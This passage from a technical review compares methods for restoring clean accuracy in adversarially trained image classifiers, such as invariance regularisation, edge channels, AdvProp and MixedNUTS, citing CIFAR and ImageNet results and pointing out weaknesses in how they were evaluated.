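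The choice of baseline can determine whether a method appears to improve both clean accuracy and robustness or to trade one for the other. The two plain ResNet-18 baselines differ by more than four points under AutoAttack. One likely reason is that Wang, Ye and colleagues report each run at its best point, before robust overfitting sets in. On CIFAR-10, invariance regularisation beats both baselines on both measures. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 67.5% clean accuracy and 23.4% under AutoAttack, both higher than Waseda and colleagues' own baseline (55.8% and 19.5%). Compared with Wang, Ye and colleagues' baseline (56.6% and 25.0%), it gains about 11 points of clean accuracy but loses 1.6 points under AutoAttack.

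Engineers can also recover clean accuracy without a new loss by training with a smaller perturbation budget. Waseda and colleagues measured this on WideResNet-34-10, using a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's parameters during training. They tested every network at a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with perturbed parameters | 8/255 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
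| TRADES with perturbed parameters | 5/255 | 87.8% | 52.6% |
| TRADES with perturbed parameters | 4/255 | 89.4% | 50.7% |
| Invariance regularisation | 8/255 | 90.8% | 51.2% |
| Invariance regularisation | 9/255 | 89.8% | 52.6% |

When robust accuracy is equal, at 52.6%, invariance regularisation improves clean accuracy by two points. At the standard training budget, the improvement appears to be six points, but robust accuracy is also four points lower.

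Averaging a network's parameters over the course of training, another technique that adds little computation, also helps. With it, invariance regularisation reached 90.1% accuracy on clean images and 54.0% under AutoAttack on the same network. Robust Perception, built on a strong method that also averages parameters, was less accurate on clean images (86.8%) but more accurate under AutoAttack (55.0%).

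### Has the lost shape information come back?

None of these papers seems to have measured whether the new losses change a network's use of shape or background. The work on sparse fine-tuning comes closest, with tests on corrupted images and newly collected photographs, but these don't separate an object's outline from its texture, or the object from its surroundings. Higher clean accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has recovered lost information about shape.

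The losses do not favour networks that use shape. If a network recognises ships by the water behind them, which small perturbations hardly change, the TRADES penalty is close to zero. The clean-image term is also small as long as the ships in the training set are at sea. The newer methods compare scores, probabilities or internal representations, or change the labels, but none distinguishes an object from its background.

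Some of the recovered accuracy probably comes from fragile features. Invariance regularisation correctly classifies 6.6 more clean images in every 100 than TRADES does in the same study, but only 0.5 more attacked ones, so an attacker can still reverse nearly all of the net gain. Waseda and colleagues also tested their network with the normalisation layers meant for clean images, keeping all the other layers the same. Clean accuracy rose from 87.9% to 92.8%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 52.1% to 2.0%.

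The fragile features could be textures or thin parts of the object, such as a deer's legs. Testing the networks on silhouettes and photographs of single parts would help to distinguish the two. Wang and Liu have published their code, as have Wang, Ye and colleagues, so other researchers could retrain the networks and run these tests without much difficulty.

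## Can shape training, better data or combined classifiers recover what is lost?

Adding training images, or combining the robust classifier with a second one, can recover much of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training while keeping most of the robustness. It is much less clear whether any method recovers lost shape information. Several methods try to make networks rely on shape, but hardly any of the studies measured whether the networks did.

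Zhao and colleagues proposed regularised adversarial training for shape in 2021, but only in half a sentence. They did not suggest a loss function or a way to separate shape from other robust features, such as broad patches of colour.

### Adding an edge map

Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, had already combined shape with adversarial training by adding a rough line drawing of each photograph to the network's input as a fourth channel, next to red, green and blue. An edge detector makes the drawing by marking where brightness changes sharply, and small perturbations rarely move these lines. During training, the program attacks the image, redraws the edges from the attacked version, and trains the network on both the clean and the attacked image. It also redraws the edges at test time.

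On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on photographs alone had 80.7% clean accuracy and 45.0% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Adding an edge channel raised these to 83.4% and 66.1%. The edges help only when added to the photographs, because a network with standard training on edge maps alone reached 49.0% clean accuracy.

The gain in robustness is probably much smaller than it looks. The attack altered all four channels, but the program then replaced the attacked edge map with a new one. Without this replacement, the same network scored 15.5%. The attack therefore did most of its damage through a channel that the defence discarded. An attacker who knew about the replacement would concentrate on the photograph.

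Such an attacker would have to get past the edge detector, whose output is either 0 or 1 and so gives PGD no useful gradient. Borji built imitation detectors that do have gradients. Attacks that fooled the imitations mostly failed against the real system, but this shows only that those particular attacks don't carry over. A search without gradients, such as Square Attack, would be a better test. Borji ran one such attack, but only on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. The CIFAR-10 network's 39.2% accuracy at 32/255, four times the usual budget, is another reason for doubt.

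Other methods keep only the edges of a photograph. EdgeNetRob trains a classifier on the edge map, and EdgeGANRob first has a second network fill in new textures. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023), both improve robustness but significantly lower clean accuracy. They could also lose the parts that shape training is meant to protect, since a brown torso in front of brown grass may leave no edge.

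### Penalising fine detail

Training on images with randomised textures, as Geirhos and colleagues did, makes networks rely more on shape and makes them more robust to common image defects. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tried to get a similar effect with two additions to the ordinary loss.

The first addition discourages the use of fine detail. In each of the network's first three layers, the program blurs the layer's input and compares the outputs with and without the blur:

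$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + 0.2\sum_{\text{layers}}\text{MSE}\big(a(x),\,a(x')\big).$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $x'$ is the blurred version of the layer's input $x$, $a$ is the layer's output, and MSE is the mean squared difference. If a filter that responds to a deer's coat outputs 0.8 before blurring and 0.2 after, its squared difference is 0.36, which adds 0.072 to the loss. A filter that follows the deer's outline and outputs 0.8 before blurring and 0.7 after adds only 0.002.

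The second addition, supervised contrastive learning, pulls together the network's representations of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. Ranabhat and colleagues reason that cats, for example, differ in colour but have similar faces, so the features a class shares should mostly be shapes. They admit that the network could use shared backgrounds instead. For example, it could recognise ships by the water around them.

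The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The corrupted images have 19 kinds of defect.

| Training | Clean | All corrupted | Blurred | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 84.8% | 68.3% | 70.9% | 51.5% |
| With blur penalty | 84.2% | 68.6% | 72.8% | 49.6% |
| With contrastive term | 86.2% | 69.1% | 71.7% | 51.1% |

The blur penalty helped mainly on blurred images. The contrastive term raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points, but from a low baseline. Hou and Liu's standard ResNet-18 reached 95.1% on the same dataset, so the gain might disappear with better training.

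Ranabhat and colleagues didn't attack any of the networks, and they left tests on stylised images to future work. They also didn't use adversarial training, so their study doesn't test the proposal from Zhao and colleagues, although either term would be easy to add to an adversarial loss.

Unlike the random backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues used, these methods don't tell the network which pixels belong to the object.

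### Learning a robust dataset directly

The original robust dataset copies the features of one adversarially trained network, so it loses whatever that network ignores. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* does without a source network and searches for training images $X'$ that make a new network robust:

$$\min_{X'}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(\theta(X'),\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i\big).$$

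Here $\theta(X')$ are the parameters that a network learns from $X'$ with standard training, and $x_i$ are the original photographs. Solving this exactly would mean training a network from scratch after every change to the images. The method takes a shortcut:

1. Start with $X'$ equal to the original photographs.
2. Update the network by one ordinary training step on a batch from $X'$.
3. Use PGD to attack the matching original photographs.
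4. Change the images in $X'$ slightly, in the direction that lowers the network's loss on the attacked photographs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

The next table compares the result with the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, except the two l2 figures for the copied features, which come from PGD. A ResNet-18 trained on the original photographs had 93.2% clean accuracy.

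| Budget | Clean, copied features | Clean, learned dataset | Robust, copied features | Robust, learned dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity 2/255 | 77.5% | 87.2% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| l-infinity 4/255 | 78.6% | 85.6% | 14.6% | 26.8% |
| l2 0.25 | 85.4% | 86.6% | 48.2% | 59.5% |
| l2 0.5 | 85.4% | 85.1% | 21.9% | 27.4% |

The learned dataset is clearly better at small perturbation budgets, but robust accuracy halves between 2/255 and 4/255, and the paper has no CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. An earlier dataset, which Tsilivis and colleagues optimised for robustness, failed under AutoAttack at 8/255. The paper's networks also started with parameters learned from ordinary photographs, so some of their clean accuracy may come from the original images.

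The main advantage is speed. Making the dataset took about two hours on one graphics processor, and adapting a classifier to it took at most ten minutes, compared with more than a day for adversarial training. A classifier adapted to a dataset a tenth of the size still reached 83.3% clean accuracy and 37.7% robust accuracy at 2/255.

This method may also preserve more of each object. Every image starts as the photograph that its label describes, so a deer's body is there at the start, with no remnants of an unrelated picture. But the paper doesn't test which parts survive, and its theory suggests that the method discards some information by design. In the model from Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones, an optimal dataset keeps the strong feature and sets the weak ones to a constant. If the strong feature is right 97% of the time, the new classifier is 97%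 accurate with or without an attack, but it can't reach the 99% that the weak features would allow.

### Robustness in a handful of images

Dataset distillation compresses a large dataset into a few artificial images per class. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2025), Xue, Li and colleagues tried to make networks trained on these images robust to adversarial perturbations. They built on SRe2L, an existing method that trains a network on the full dataset and then uses that network to generate the images.

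Adding adversarial training to that first network didn't work, even with a budget of only 1/255. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, clean accuracy with ten images per class fell from 42.4% to 12.8%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 5.0% to 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes.

Their own method, GUARD, penalises curvature, which is how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. Where curvature is high, a small perturbation can raise the loss much more than the gradient at the original image suggests. The penalised loss is

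$$L(x)+\lambda\left\lVert\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is a step of length 1 in the direction of the gradient, $h$ sets how far to move and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. This needs only one extra gradient calculation per step, with no search for an attack.

| Dataset | Images per class | Clean, SRe2L | Clean, GUARD | AutoAttack, SRe2L | AutoAttack, GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
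| ImageNette | 10 | 42.4% | 57.9% | 5.0% | 19.7% |
| ImageNette | 100 | 85.8% | 83.4% | 17.9% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 46.8% | 39.9% | 0.5% | 7.0% |

The penalty raised clean accuracy on the smallest dataset and lowered it on the other two. All the attacks used a budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. The 64.8% under AutoAttack is also suspect, because the same network scored only 57.5% under PGD, which should normally be the weaker attack. Xue and colleagues note that the distilled images look like blends of several objects. Such blending could easily scramble the arrangement of an object's parts, but they didn't test the networks for shape.

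### Generated images

Training on generated images has raised clean and robust accuracy together more than any other approach. The best example is the largest transformer from Wu and colleagues, though its size and long training also helped.

The main drawback is the computation needed to generate the images and attack them repeatedly during training. More images of the same kind also don't discourage a network from relying on misleading cues. An image generator trained on photographs of ships will usually put water behind its ships, so the network can still use the water to recognize them.

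### Natural changes in place of attacks

Another option is to train on changes that a camera might produce instead of on attacks. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, used six: elastic distortion, wavy distortion, a large dot covering part of the image, noise, blur and faded colour. They adjusted the strength of each change, and of an adversarial attack, until it lowered a standard ResNet-152's accuracy by ten points. They then trained each network on clean images mixed with one kind of changed image.

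Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on all five datasets except CIFAR-10. Training with natural changes mostly left clean accuracy intact, and all six kinds of change raised it on CIFAR-10. Networks trained this way also resisted the attack. On datasets of bird species and car models, training with natural changes recovered the full ten points, and on two others it left a drop of only two or three points. Adversarial training made networks worse at handling natural changes.

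These results provide almost no evidence about robustness at the usual budgets, because the attack was tiny. A follow-up, *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021), reports that the mean squared change to each CIFAR-10 pixel value was 0.02 for the attack and 11.79 for noise. The larger entries in the same list only make sense on a 0 to 255 scale, so the attack typically changed each value by about 0.14 on that scale. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of 8, more than fifty times as much.

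Natural training takes little compute because it involves no search for a harmful perturbation. In the follow-up, training starts with clean images and adds the changed ones later. This worked better on CIFAR-10 than replacing clean images with changed ones from the start. Gulshad and Smeulders report that it also raised clean accuracy on STL-10, another ten-class dataset.

### Separate normalisation layers

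Training on adversarial images can raise accuracy on clean images above that of standard training. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) attributes the usual loss of accuracy to sharing batch normalisation layers between clean and adversarial images. Like the later method of Waseda and colleagues, the paper's method, AdvProp, trains with separate layers for each, but at test time it uses the layers for clean images.

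| ImageNet network | Standard | Clean and attacked images, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

ResNet-50 lost 3.2 points with shared layers but gained 0.4 with separate ones. EfficientNet-B7, a much larger network, gained 0.6 points even with shared layers. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks can learn to handle both kinds of image at once. But design also matters, because a ResNet-200 with shared layers still lost 1.4 points.

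AdvProp also provides some direct evidence about shape. It raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on stylised ImageNet photographs from 21.8% to 26.6%. Training on adversarial images with shared layers had already raised it to 25.1%, so most of the gain came from the adversarial images rather than the separate layers. The improvement is modest, and the network still misclassifies almost three quarters of these images.

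AdvProp greatly increases training time. With five attack steps per image, followed by training on both the original and perturbed versions, it needs about seven passes through the network instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) aims to reduce this, and reports that simply shortening the training severely lowers accuracy. Running the finished network takes no extra computation.

AdvProp probably also loses most of the robustness. Xie and colleagues did not report its accuracy under attack, but the network from Waseda and colleagues lost nearly all its robustness when it used the layers for clean images.

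### Combining two classifiers

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, keep the standard and robust classifiers separate and combine their answers. Neither network needs any further training. The score for class $i$ is

$$(1-\alpha)\,s_i+\alpha\,p_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for the label that the standard classifier chooses and 0 for all others, $p_i$ is the robust classifier's probability, and $\alpha$ is a weight between ½ and 1. If the two disagree, the robust classifier's answer wins only if it is more probable than the standard classifier's answer by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, according to the robust classifier itself.

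With $\alpha = 0.6$, this threshold is 0.67. Suppose an attack makes the standard classifier label a deer as a ship, while the robust one gives "deer" 0.90 and "ship" 0.05. The difference of 0.85 is above the threshold, so the combined answer is "deer". Now suppose the standard classifier correctly labels an unaltered photograph of a horse, but the robust one gives "deer" 0.55 and "horse" 0.40. The difference of 0.15 is below the threshold, so the combined answer is "horse".

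The method depends on robust classifiers being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in a range of published models. They strengthen it by normalising the robust classifier's scores, pushing the low ones towards zero, raising the rest to a power and rescaling them. For example, with a power of 3, a scale of 0.3 and only the top two classes, scores of 2.5 and 1.0 give class probabilities that differ by 0.64 before the transformation and 0.98 after it, well above the threshold. For scores of 1.5 and 1.4, the difference rises only from 0.05 to 0.09.

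A search over 512 settings finds the transformation that puts the fewest wrong answers above the threshold on clean images. On the two CIFAR datasets, it must also keep at least 98.5% of the correct answers under attack above the threshold. Engineers can change that percentage later to favour clean or robust accuracy, whereas TRADES requires training a new network for each balance.

On CIFAR-100, the combination raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points, from about 75% to 83%, and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. On CIFAR-10, the published changes in error imply that clean accuracy rose from about 93.3% to 95.2% and robust accuracy fell from about 71.1% to 69.7%. On ImageNet, clean errors fell by 12% and errors under attack rose by 2.6%. Bai and colleagues used versions of AutoAttack adapted to their method, so these robust accuracies are fairly trustworthy.

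The combination has to run a second network on every image, which adds at least 25% to the computation of the robust classifier alone, and more if the standard network is relatively large. Bai and colleagues also trained a single TRADES network as large as their combination, and it did no better than a smaller one. They suspect that the training schedule didn't suit the larger network, so this isn't good evidence that combining networks works better than enlarging one. On CIFAR-10, the single transformer from Wu and colleagues does better than the combination on both measures, although it could also serve as the robust half of a combination.

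### Comparing the methods

The figures below come from different networks and datasets, so they show what each method achieved but don't rank the methods precisely. Each arrow points from a study's baseline to its result.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Direct test of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge channel | CIFAR-10, 80.7% → 83.4% (baseline: adversarial training) | PGD and other attacks only | None |
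| Blur penalty | CIFAR-10, 84.8% → 84.2% (baseline: standard) | No attacks | None |
| Contrastive term | CIFAR-10, 84.8% → 86.2% (baseline: standard) | No attacks | None |
| Learned robust dataset | CIFAR-10, 93.2% → 85.6% (baseline: standard) | 26.8% at 4/255 | None |
| GUARD, 100 images per class | ImageNette, 85.8% → 83.4% (baseline: SRe2L) | 64.8% at 1/255 | None |
| Generated images, large transformer | CIFAR-10, 95.8% | 75.0% at 8/255 | None |
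| Natural changes | Mostly unchanged, higher on CIFAR-10 (baseline: standard) | Very small attacks only | None |
| AdvProp | ImageNet, 84.5% → 85.2% (baseline: standard) | No attacks | Stylised images, 21.8% → 26.6% |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-10, 93.3% → 95.2% (baseline: robust classifier) | 69.7% at 8/255 | None |

Generated images and MixedNUTS are the only convincing choices here for someone who needs both clean and robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget. But MixedNUTS is unlikely to restore robust shape information, because it gains clean accuracy by relying on the standard classifier. Under attack, the robust classifier still has to recognise images with the features it already had.

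Covering part of the image may be the most promising of these ideas for missing parts. A network that often sees deer with their heads hidden has to learn something from the rest of the animal. Gulshad and colleagues used such images only as an alternative to adversarial training. Combining the two and testing the network on photographs of single parts would be an easy first attempt at what Zhao and colleagues proposed.
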